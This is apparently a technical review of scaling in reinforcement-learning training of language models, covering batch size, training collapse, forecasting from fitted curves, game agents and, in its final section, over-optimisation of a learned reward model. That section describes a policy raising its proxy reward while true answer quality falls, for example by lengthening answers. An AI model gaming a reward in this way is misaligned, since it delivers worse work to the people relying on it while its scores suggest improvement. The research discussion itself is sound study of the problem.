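Raising the learning rate makes every step longer, which makes curvature matter more. Suppose a step of length x improves the model by x − 0.05x². The table uses invented numbers to compare a small batch with one four times as large.

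| Learning rate | Batch | Steps | Length of step | Total movement | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Small | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Original | Large | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Doubled | Small | 8 | 2 | 16 | 14.4 |
| Doubled | Large | 2 | 8 | 16 | 9.6 |

The large batch achieves 84% of the small batch's improvement at the original learning rate but only 67% at the doubled rate. B* therefore shrinks as the learning rate grows. McCandlish and colleagues' critical batch size doesn't depend on the learning rate in this way, because their theory assumes the best rate for each batch size. Under the square-root rule, a run can become inefficient long before the batch reaches the noise scale. In the *Two Clocks* runs, the noise scale was above 60,000 rollouts after the first few updates, while the largest batch had 1,024 rollouts per update.

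### The cost of a larger batch

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on *DAPO*'s 17,000 mathematics problems, with rollout batches of 512, 1,536, 4,096 and 8,192, each used for eight updates. A full run had 98,304 rollouts, eight per prompt. It therefore used 12,288 prompts, less than one pass through the set, so repeated prompts can't explain the results.

The study uses an exponent, α, to summarise how the number of rollouts needed to reach a given accuracy changes with batch size. Multiplying the batch size by k multiplies the number of rollouts by k^α. An exponent of 0 means that larger batches need no extra rollouts, and an exponent of 1 means that doubling the batch doubles the number of rollouts. The table shows the results for three learning rates.

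| Learning rate at B = 512 | α | Rollouts needed at B = 4,096, relative to 512 | Implied B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.15 | 1.4 | 9,300 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 1.8 | 4,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.44 | 2.5 | 1,900 |

At the middle rate, going from 512 to 1,536 rollouts cost little, and the penalty grew with the larger batches.

The trend is in the predicted direction but smaller than predicted. According to the formula, raising the learning rate tenfold should reduce B* at least tenfold, but the implied value fell about fivefold. In runs with one update per batch, the exponent didn't rise with the learning rate; it was 0.17 at 10⁻⁶ and 0.13 at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Curvature should matter in those runs too, so staleness may cause part of the trend in the runs with eight updates. With one or two seeds per setting, the difference between 0.17 and 0.13 could be noise.

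The one-update runs also qualify Li and colleagues' finding. In these runs, a batch of 4,096 needed about 20–45% more rollouts than a batch of 512, even with the square-root rule and no stale data. Li and colleagues trained a much larger model, and their evaluations were too far apart to rule out an increase of this size.

Splitting a batch has an effect similar to raising the learning rate. At the same learning rate, making eight updates instead of one multiplies movement per rollout by √8, or about 2.8. With batches of 512 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, final accuracy was 25.1% with eight updates and 19.0% with one. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, it was 27.2% with one update, and 22.9% and 4.8% in the two seeds with eight. Raising the learning rate could therefore give some of the benefit of splitting without training on stale data.

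Larger batches also needed more rollouts in three replications, each with one seed. On DeepScaleR, another set of mathematics problems, a batch of 4,096 needed about twice as many rollouts as a batch of 512. The ratio was also about two for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct it was 6.2, but that figure is unreliable because the large-batch run stayed near 7.5% accuracy for half of its length, just below the 8% target. A small error in accuracy could greatly change when the run reached the target. All the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

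### Collapse after a fixed number of rollouts

To predict when training will collapse, *Two Clocks* adds a hypothesis: a run fails once its average movements, adding up in a nearly constant direction, reach some threshold distance. Movement per update is proportional to η × √b, so the number of updates before failure is proportional to 1 / (η × √b). Each update uses b rollouts, which gives

N_fail = C × √b / η

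where C depends on the model and the task. Under the square-root rule, η = κ × √b, so N_fail = C / κ for every batch size. With the fitted value C = 0.044, a batch of 512 with η = 10⁻⁵ has b = 64 and should fail after 0.044 × 8 / 0.00001 = 35,200 rollouts. For a batch of 4,096, b is 512 and η is 2.83 × 10⁻⁵, which gives the same answer.

The test left out clipping because clipping delays collapse. The table shows when the gradients began to blow up, converted from updates to rollouts.

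| Rollout batch | Rollouts per update | Updates before failure | Rollouts before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 648 | 41,472 |
| 4,096, first seed | 512 | 56 | 28,672 |
| 4,096, second seed | 512 | 80 | 40,960 |

Both batch sizes failed after roughly 30,000 to 50,000 rollouts, whether failure is defined as the start of the blow-up or the point at which accuracy halved. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of rounds before failure differed by a factor of six between the two batch sizes, but the number of rollouts differed by a factor of only 1.3.

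This agreement doesn't prove that steady drift causes collapse. If random movement were the cause, N_fail would be proportional to b / η², which is also the same for every batch size under the square-root rule. The two explanations make different predictions when only the learning rate changes. Halving it should double N_fail if drift is the cause and quadruple it if random movement is. Across 21 unclipped runs, N_fail varied as 1 / η raised to a power of about 0.7. That is much closer to the power of 1 expected from drift than to the 2 expected from random movement, though one of the two fits has a 90% interval that ends just below 1.

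Individual runs could fail well before or after the point the formula predicts. With a batch of 4,096 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the formula predicts failure at about 100,000 rollouts, but one seed failed at around 30,000 and later recovered, while the other had not failed by 147,000. Fourteen of the 18 runs that failed did so within a factor of 1.5 of the prediction, so the formula is useful as a rough guide but not as an exact limit.

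Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, found a similar relation at a fixed batch size. They trained two Llama models, generating rollouts with weights that they refreshed every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The runs that collapsed did so after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷. The number of updates before collapse was therefore exactly inversely proportional to the learning rate, though the researchers could time each collapse only to the nearest refresh.

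But their results also show that the law does not hold at low learning rates. With a refresh every 32 updates, four runs with learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸ lasted about 1,400 updates without collapsing, more than twice as long as the law predicts. Training seems to be stable below some learning rate, rather than just slower to collapse. The *Two Clocks* formula, however, predicts eventual collapse at any learning rate.

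C also can't be carried over from one setup to another. If the longest ScaleRL run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the formula with C = 0.044 predicts collapse after about 4 million rollouts. The run used 15 million and remained stable, but it had a different model and a loss function designed to handle stale data.

### How clipping helps the larger batch

In the clipped runs, the larger batch started more slowly but sometimes finished higher. The table gives final accuracy in per cent with eight updates per batch, and lists both seeds' results where one collapsed.

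| Learning rate at B = 512 | B = 512 | B = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 25.1 | 24.0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 22.9 and 4.8 | 25.4 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 19.9 and 1.3 | about 23 |

At the lowest rate, where accuracy didn't collapse with either batch size, the smaller batch kept a slight lead. At the higher rates it lost that lead because its accuracy declined or collapsed late in the run. The larger batch finished higher because it remained stable, so these results don't show that less noisy gradients lead to a better final model. They also suggest that a larger batch can overtake a smaller one for a different reason than in ScaleRL's fitted curves, where the smaller batch levels off without declining.

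Without clipping, the formula predicts no such difference in stability. Clipping creates one because the square-root rule gives the larger batch a higher learning rate. Its token ratios therefore move away from 1 faster within each round, and more tokens reach the clipping limits. From the fourth update on, the spread of the log ratios was about 2.8 times as wide with a batch of 4,096 as with 512, matching the √8 ratio between their learning rates. In one matched pair of settings, clipping delayed failure from about 19,000 to 36,000 rollouts for the smaller batch and from 21,000 to 87,000 for the larger one.

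When the team recomputed updates from saved models at the highest of the three rates, clipping removed only about 0.5% of the larger batch's tokens, but their combined gradient was 50–70% as long as the full gradient. Even so, clipping does not seem to explain why larger batches learn slowly, because the gap remained without it. With wider clipping limits, the larger batch learned faster at first, reaching 15% accuracy after 10,000 rollouts instead of 14,000, but one seed later declined to 20.2% and the other collapsed to 7.8%.

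Tian and colleagues found the same tradeoff with 1,024 updates per batch. Ordinary limits kept training stable but accuracy lower, while with very loose limits the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to low-scoring answers containing a token that the current model would almost never produce. GRPO kept training on the rest of such an answer, even though the model was now very unlikely to write its beginning. Discarding these answers kept training stable under loose limits. Average accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary GRPO on four of five models, and training was about 1.5 times as fast.

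Tian and colleagues used batches of 32,768 prompts but only 32 prompts per update. This fits the formula, in which B* grows with the number of updates per batch, so a very large rollout batch need not mean long steps. Staleness still set a limit. With 4,096 updates in total, average accuracy on one model was 48.0% with four batches and 45.7% with one.

Clipping could also measure change from a more recent model. Hilton and colleagues argue that clipping should control how fast the model changes, however old the data are. In 16 video games, they used the model that generated the data to correct for staleness and a recent model to set the clipping limits. Performance then held up well until the data were about eight rounds old.

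### Starting small and switching

If small batches learn faster and large ones last longer, a run could start with small batches and switch to large ones. *Two Clocks* tested this at the middle learning rate. Training used batches of 512 for the first 24,576 rollouts, then batches of 4,096 or 8,192 for the remaining three quarters. At the switch, the team reset the optimizer and briefly warmed up the learning rate again. Both schedules did much better than using the large batch throughout and came close to the best fixed batch size, 1,536. Switching to 4,096 after about 25,000, 49,000 or 74,000 rollouts made little difference, but switching after 12,000 lost part of the early lead.

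McCandlish and colleagues had earlier proposed growing the batch for a different reason, namely that the noise scale rises during training. In the ten Atari games, Park's growing batches scored higher than the default fixed batch in every game and higher than all three fixed sizes in seven, though several differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. A growing batch helped more with larger networks, but Park did not test language models.

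For a run as short as those in *Two Clocks*, a fixed batch of 1,536 is simpler than switching batch sizes partway through and takes about as many rounds of generation. The fixed batch needs 64 rounds, while switching from 512 to 4,096 needs 66 (48 + 18) and switching from 512 to 8,192 needs 57. Switching would have a larger advantage in longer runs. With ten times as many rollouts, switching to 4,096 would need 282 rounds and the fixed batch 640.

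But such a run might become unstable. At the middle learning rate, the formula predicts collapse after about 70,000 rollouts without clipping. If clipping delays collapse fourfold, as it did in the matched pair, even a run with the larger batch would collapse at around 280,000 rollouts, well short of 983,040. A run that long would probably need a lower learning rate, which would also raise the critical batch size and leave less reason to start with a small batch.

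## How far the fitted curves predict

The collapse formula in *Two Clocks* did not hold for ScaleRL's longest run, and curves fitted to scores can also predict poorly outside the conditions they were fitted under. Researchers use the term "scaling law" for four different claims, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| A simple curve describes one run | The distance between the curve and the scores used to fit it |
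| The early part of a run predicts the rest | Later scores from the same run, left out of the fit |
| Small runs predict a larger model or another recipe | Runs with the new model or recipe, left out of the fit |
| One law holds across tasks | Several unrelated tasks, with constants from one used to predict another |

### Several curves can fit the same run

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared ScaleRL's sigmoid with a log-linear curve, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO for 200 rounds, using 512 prompts per round and 16 rollouts per prompt. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and another added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to scores on three mathematics benchmarks, one coding benchmark and one planning benchmark.

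Both curves accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the average score (an R² above 0.99). On single benchmarks, R² ranged from about 0.85 to 0.99 and was lowest for coding and planning. When a score rises steadily, any curve that rises at about the right rate will have a high R².

The two curves also have nearly the same shape in the middle of a run. If q is the share of the total gain that a run has achieved, the slope of the sigmoid against the natural logarithm of compute is

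(A − R₀) × B × q × (1 − q)

The product q × (1 − q) is 0.25 when q is a half and 0.22 when q is a third or two-thirds. The slope changes by only 11% between a third and two-thirds, so the sigmoid is almost a straight line in that range.

The table shows three invented curves that a developer might fit to scores between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours. Two are sigmoids that start from a score of 0.2. One has a ceiling of 0.8, with B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000, and the other has a ceiling of 1.0, with B = 0.79 and C_mid = 2,000. The third curve is log-linear and gains 0.1 with each doubling of GPU-hours.

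| GPU-hours | Sigmoid, ceiling 0.8 | Sigmoid, ceiling 1.0 | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 (end of fitted range) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 20,000 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Within the fitted range, the curves are less than one percentage point apart. A test with 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 1.6 points at these scores, so it could hardly distinguish them. At twice the compute the curves still differ by at most three points, but at ten times they differ by up to 16. The log-linear curve reaches a perfect score at 32,000 GPU-hours and keeps rising.

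Cheng, Huang and colleagues derived both curves from a simplified model in which RL shifts probability between strategies that the language model already has. For the case of a single training prompt, they proved that each curve is a good approximation over a limited stretch of training. This helps explain why both fit so well, but it gives no reason to trust either far beyond the fitted range.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training prompts also grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps in a large commercial model, and that accuracy on held-out tasks rose. Meta calls the gains predictable, but its page gives no fitted constants, range or forecast error. The result is therefore evidence that a log-linear curve describes the run, but it doesn't show that anyone predicted the later steps from the earlier ones.

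A curve plotted against training steps could also have a different shape if it were plotted against GPU-hours. Meta penalised long reasoning, and on some tests the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then shortened its reasoning, then lengthened it again. The compute per step probably changed with the length of the reasoning.

### Forecasting the rest of a run

Cheng, Huang and colleagues continued both runs to round 350, which took nearly twice the compute used for fitting. The mathematics scores and the five-benchmark average stayed close to the forecasts. Coding and planning scores scattered more, so an accurate forecast for the average does not guarantee accurate forecasts for the individual benchmarks.

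Which curve better predicted later scores depended on the training prompts. The log-linear curve was closer when the prompts were all mathematics problems. When coding problems were added, scores levelled off on several benchmarks, and the log-linear curve increasingly overpredicted them. A developer at round 200 could not have chosen between the curves by how well they fit, because their R² values differed by at most 0.04 on every benchmark. There was only one run per prompt set, so the difference between prompt sets could also be due to chance.

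The fitted ceilings were less reliable than the short forecasts. For the run with coding problems, the ceiling on the coding benchmark was 0.485 when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in steps. The score at round 200 was 0.367, so fits to the same scores left room for either about 12 points of improvement or about one. For the other run, the ceiling on MATH500 was 1.0, the highest value the fit allowed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues caution against treating such values as long-run limits.

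Fitted ceilings can be more stable when a run covers more of the curve. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6%. Removing a random half of the data changed it by a similar amount, with a standard deviation of 1.1%. But removing the last 30% tests a forecast to only 1.4 times the compute used for the fit, and the score was a cumulative solve rate, which can't fall even if performance later declines. The paper recommends fitted curves as an additional way to compare algorithms, not as a substitute for long runs.

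These tests and ScaleRL's extensions support forecasts to about two or three times the fitted compute. Longer forecasts have another problem because none of these curves includes D, the number of prompts. If the prompt set stays the same, ten times the compute means about ten times as many passes through it.

The mathematics run in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* made 2.1 passes through its prompt set (200 × 512 / 48,000) by the end of the fitted range and 3.7 by the end of the extension. Ten times the compute of the fitted range would mean about 21 passes if the compute per round stayed constant. Extending ScaleRL's longest run tenfold would take it from 18 passes to about 180, well past the 100 at which Tan and colleagues saw overfitting. A curve fitted to a run's first few passes can't be used to predict when repetition will start to do harm.

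### From small models to larger ones

Predicting how a larger model will perform is a stronger test of a fitted curve than predicting the rest of a training run. Tan and colleagues' power law passed one such test, but only from 32 to 72 billion parameters, within one model family and on one kind of problem.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, from July 2026, examines whether a model's pre-training predicts its score after RL. The study used chess so that its models could be small enough to train many times. The models learned first from records of human games and then from examples of chess reasoning. In the RL stage, which used GRPO, they received a reward of 1 for a puzzle only if every move was right. The study covered 36 combinations of model size and amount of pre-training, with four sizes from 20 to 680 million parameters.

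Most of the RL runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so the study fitted a log-linear curve to each:

score = score at reference compute + gain per tenfold × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

Models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at a reference level of 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations and −0.99 at 10²⁰. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute was larger for models pre-trained on more tokens (correlation 0.84).

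A rank correlation of −0.99 means that sorting the models by pre-training loss puts them in almost exactly the order of their scores after RL. It doesn't measure how many points a forecast would be off by. The scores also come from the fitted lines, so for any run that stopped before 10²⁰ operations, the score at that level is an extrapolation. Extending the lines gives more weight to their slopes, which also depend on pre-training, and this may partly explain why the correlation gets stronger.

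The researchers also predicted each run's result from a law fitted to the other runs, which worked well when they supplied the model's measured pre-training loss. But most of the omitted runs had neighbours with slightly more and slightly less pre-training, so the test was closer to interpolating between known runs than to predicting results for a larger model.

The fitted law can suggest how to divide compute between pre-training and RL. RL's best share rises from about 20% of the total for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The study applies the law to models of up to 2 billion parameters but did not train chess models that large. The law fails near saturation. The strongest models had little left to gain on easy puzzles, so their slopes shrank. The study therefore fitted its main law to puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

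The same pattern appeared in a separate experiment on a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. The researchers fitted new constants to these runs. The results suggest that pre-training loss helps predict RL performance in both settings, but they don't suggest that chess runs can be used to predict mathematics scores.

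There is much weaker evidence that one recipe's results can be used to predict another's. A developer can use the fits by Khatri and colleagues to compare recipes after running each for a while, but not to predict the ceiling of an untested recipe.

### Forecasts for game-playing agents

The longest forecasts are for agents that learn games without pre-training. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng and colleagues trained agents on the shooting game StarPilot and on Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. They fitted laws for performance and for the best batch size, learning rate and model size, then tested each law at larger budgets.

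For the batch size and learning rate, Zheng and colleagues used seven budgets between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations. At each budget they tried seven batch sizes and seven learning rates on models of four sizes. Because the best setting in such a grid depends partly on chance, they resampled the random seeds 1,000 times, recorded the best setting each time, and fitted power laws to all the recorded settings.

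In the final fits, multiplying compute by ten multiplies the best batch size by about 2.5 in StarPilot and 1.8 in Craftax. The best learning rate hardly changes. It is unclear whether it rises or falls in Craftax, because the paper's text describes a small increase with compute while its table of final fits shows a small decrease.

Laws fitted to budgets of up to 10¹⁶ operations predicted the settings for a budget of 10¹⁷. In StarPilot, the predicted settings scored 32.0 and the best settings in the grid scored 32.3. In Craftax, the scores were 63.5 and 64.8. The test shows that the laws can find good settings, but it doesn't confirm the exponents precisely, since many neighbouring settings may score almost as well.

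The square-root rule applies when only the batch size changes. In Zheng and colleagues' laws, total compute and model size also change, so a nearly constant learning rate does not contradict the rule. They used the rule themselves to correct the learning rate after rounding the predicted batch size to a power of two.

Zheng and colleagues measured performance with their chess-style (Elo) ratings instead of raw scores. They fitted a log-linear law to the ratings at compute budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, then tested it at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹.

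| Rating | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted at 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Best measured at 10¹⁸ | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Predicted at 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Achieved at 10¹⁹ | 1,312 | 2,186 |

At 10¹⁸, the law's prediction was too high for one game and too low for the other. At 10¹⁹, it was about 80 points too high for both, so an agent as strong as predicted would outscore the real one about 61% of the time. On the fitted lines, 80 points correspond to slightly more than a doubling of compute.

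The forecasts were still much better than assuming no progress beyond 10¹⁷. The fitted ratings at 10¹⁷ were about 400 points below the StarPilot result at 10¹⁹ and 370 points below the Craftax result, and the forecast errors were nearly four-fifths smaller than those gaps. This is a more demanding test than ScaleRL's longest extension, where very little improvement remained to predict.

The overprediction could mean that progress slows at high compute, or that better settings were available, since at 10¹⁹ Zheng and colleagues tested only the configuration that their laws recommended. That configuration still set a record in Craftax, with 54.0% compared with 20.6% for the previous best published agent. The new agent trained on 135 billion frames of play and the earlier one on 4 billion.

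### Does one law hold across tasks?

An earlier study by Hilton, Tang and Schulman gave more reason to expect a common law. Game scores can rise unevenly with compute, so they replaced the score with what they call intrinsic performance. An agent's intrinsic performance, I, is the smallest amount of compute with which any model in the same family can reach that agent's score. If S is model size and E is the number of interactions with the game, their law is

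I^(−β) = (S_c / S)^a + (E_c / E)^b

where β, S_c, E_c, a and b are constants. The formula fitted three video games at two difficulty levels, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and a simple task of labelling handwritten digits. In each case, the researchers had to leave out an early part of training.

The constants differed between tasks. The best model size grew as compute raised to a power of 0.40 to 0.65 in the three video games, 0.76 in Dota 2 and 0.66 to 0.80 in digit labelling. Hilton and colleagues thought that more careful measurements might bring all of these close to 0.5, but considered their evidence inconclusive. Other differences were too large to be measurement error. To use compute efficiently, a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on digit labelling.

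They traced part of this variation to the delay between an action and its reward. In the digits task, the number of interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly as they lengthened the period over which the algorithm shared credit for each reward. This suggests that some differences between tasks may be predictable, but the analysis assumes that each step is independent of the last, which is not true of most games or of multi-step work by language models.

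Intrinsic performance also can't predict a score that no agent has yet reached. By definition, the most efficient model at each compute budget has an intrinsic performance equal to the compute it used. The law can therefore predict how quickly a larger model will reach a known score, but not what score ten times the compute will produce.

Some tasks do have a score that scales smoothly. In CoinRun, where an agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of −0.40 in easy mode and −0.48 in hard mode. Halving that ratio takes about 5.7 times the compute in easy mode and 4.2 times in hard mode. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) successfully extrapolates Hilton and colleagues' StarPilot results with a newer formula, which supports the formula for StarPilot but provides little evidence about other games.

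Zheng and colleagues are more doubtful because the best model size in Craftax didn't grow steadily with compute at low budgets. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵, so a single log-linear law could not describe the whole frontier. They left the 10¹⁴ budget out of their Craftax fits for batch size and learning rate.

They think the rules of the game caused the reversal. On most levels, an agent has to defeat eight enemies to open the door to the next, but on the first level the door is already open. Fighting is easier to learn than finding the door, so agents learn to fight first. Once they learn to enter the dungeon, they stop fighting on the first level, even though fighting there still earns rewards. An agent that swaps one skill for another doesn't need a larger model, and for the same compute a smaller model gets more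 practice.

The agents' records fit this explanation. At 10¹⁴ operations they rarely entered the dungeon, and at 3 × 10¹⁴ they entered it but avoided fights. Zheng and colleagues connect this behavior to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. They argue that scaling depends on how an environment's rules and rewards interact with the learning algorithm, so a single law may not hold for every environment.

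One reversal in one game refutes a law that is supposed to hold everywhere, but it doesn't rule out useful laws over a limited range. Above 10¹⁵ operations, Zheng and colleagues' own Craftax law predicted the best model size at 10¹⁸ to within 3%. But a forecaster with data from only one side of such a change may be unable to predict it. Language models trained on several kinds of reward could undergo similar changes, although the study did not test such models.

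A weaker kind of regularity may be more common. He, Chen and colleagues (*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained language models to complete tasks with tools, and varied the number of environments, tasks, and rollouts for each task and environment pair. An environment here includes the available tools, how they respond and the program that checks the result. The table shows the fitted exponents for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code. Loss is the negative logarithm of the success rate, and the last column excludes the part of the loss that the fit treats as irreducible.

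| Quantity increased | Exponent | Cut in reducible loss from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Rollouts per combination | 0.11 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 settings, which included five kinds of task, several models, and both GRPO and PPO. The exponents varied, so He and colleagues claim only that the order is general. Knowing the order can help a developer decide what to collect next, but not predict the final score.

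He and colleagues kept the number of updates and rollouts fixed as they added tasks, so longer training does not explain the benefit of more tasks. In a similar comparison without tools, Tan and colleagues found little benefit from more problems. The number of environments may also matter, since He and colleagues found that adding tasks brought almost no benefit when there were few environments.

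### Why a law for one recipe can still be useful

The lack of a universal law matters less to a developer who has already chosen a model, a recipe and a set of prompts, because they mainly need to know whether a longer run is worth its cost. A forecast can also help them spot problems, since scores well below the curve may indicate a software fault or the start of a collapse.

Because each law is tied to one recipe, laws can also help compare recipes. For pre-training, Meta fitted a law to small models trained with its new recipe and estimated that the recipe could match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. In RL, however, each new recipe needs its own runs, and these have to be long enough to show whether a recipe that improves slowly at first will overtake one that improves quickly.

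This defence works only if a forecast specifies the conditions under which it applies. The table lists the minimum.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Recipe | Starting model, algorithm, learning-rate rule, updates per batch and limit on answer length |
| Prompt set | Source, number and difficulty of the prompts, with the number of passes at the end of the fit and at the forecast |
| Batch | Prompts per round and rollouts per prompt, before and after discarding uniform groups |
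| Metric | The test, the number of answers sampled, and whether its problems resemble the training prompts |
| Fitted range | The lowest and highest compute, the unit, and any data left out |
| Error | The miss on results left out of the fit, compared with the miss from assuming no further change |

Few published forecasts include all of this. Zheng and colleagues state their errors at ten and a hundred times the fitted compute, so their successes and failures are easy to judge. Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe the recipe, prompts, batch and fitted range in detail and plot the later scores against their forecasts, but their tables give R² only for the fitted range. A developer can see from the plots that the mathematics forecasts were more accurate than those for coding and planning, but can't easily derive a margin of error for a new run from them.

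## Over-optimising a learned reward

When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, training can keep raising the reward after the answers have started to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a curve that shows how quality rises, peaks and falls as the trained model moves away from the original one. They measured that distance by KL divergence, which doesn't translate directly into compute.

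### A gold model in place of human judges

Tracking the true quality of answers throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices. The researchers then used PPO to train a language model, the policy, to maximise a proxy's score. The gold model also scored the policy's answers, but these scores did not affect training.

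The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. The same happened with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain in gold score is

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d) for RL

R(d) = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n

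where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The RL formula is unreliable very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with two kinds of error. The first arises if the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. It still rises if the noise is well-behaved, so this error can't explain the fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second kind, which arises when the policy produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training data, the policy may keep lengthening its answers long after this has stopped helping.

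The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The RL formula also extrapolated from low to high divergence, but this was a weaker test because the team had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula.

### Where the gold score peaks

The slope of the RL curve is

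R′(d) = α − β × log d − β

Setting this to zero gives log d* = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point α − β × log d* equals β, so the height of the peak is β × d*. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, d* is about 10.3, the KL divergence is about 106 and the height is about 3.1.

The position of the peak is very sensitive to β:

| β (with α = 1) | d* | KL divergence at peak | Height of peak |
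|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 7.6 | 58 | 2.5 |
| 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 0.27 | 14.9 | 223 | 4.0 |

A 10% error in β changes the predicted divergence at the peak by a factor of about two, but the curve is fairly flat near the top. If training stops at x times d*, the gain is x × (1 − log x) of the peak gain, whatever the values of α and β.

| KL divergence at stopping, relative to peak | Share of peak gain |
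|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

A developer who is unsure where the peak is should stop early, because stopping at a quarter of the divergence at the peak loses 15% of the gain, while stopping at four times that divergence loses 39%.

### Proxy size, preference data and policy size

In the RL runs, α was about the same for every proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter count. A larger proxy therefore has a later and higher peak. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) also found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that larger proxies helped. They trained policies on creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used online DPO, in which the policy generates pairs of new answers and learns from the proxy's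 choice between them. A 4-billion-parameter policy still benefited from a proxy larger than itself.

A proxy's accuracy is a less reliable guide. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. But Raychev and colleagues saved one proxy at several stages of its training, and the version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3%.

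More preference data also raised the gold score in Gao and colleagues' runs, though α and β followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but one pass through 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. For RL prompts, however, Tan and colleagues found that repeating a small set worked about as well as using new problems.

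In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the peak gain in gold score depends on the amount of preference data. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gain followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, though a plain logarithm fit almost as well (0.990). If the gain is proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

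The theory from Aouad and colleagues also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies an increase of only about 0.7. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, without training a policy. The figure doesn't apply directly to PPO, which uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

Policy size had less effect on the peak. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy diverged more slowly from its starting point, so it would have needed more updates to reach the peak.

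Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier in training when the proxy was a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before choosing. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the roughly 460-step runs. This doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' finding, because the larger policies may have moved further per step and peaked at a similar KL divergence. The surviving KL records are too heavily processed to check this. With proxies that chose without reasoning, larger policies did not show this early decline.

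### Why KL divergence is not compute

Without a KL penalty, the divergence in Gao and colleagues' runs grew roughly as the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If d grows by v per update, the gold score peaks after d* / v updates. Predicting the compute needed to reach the peak therefore requires a second law that relates v to the batch size, learning rate and algorithm.

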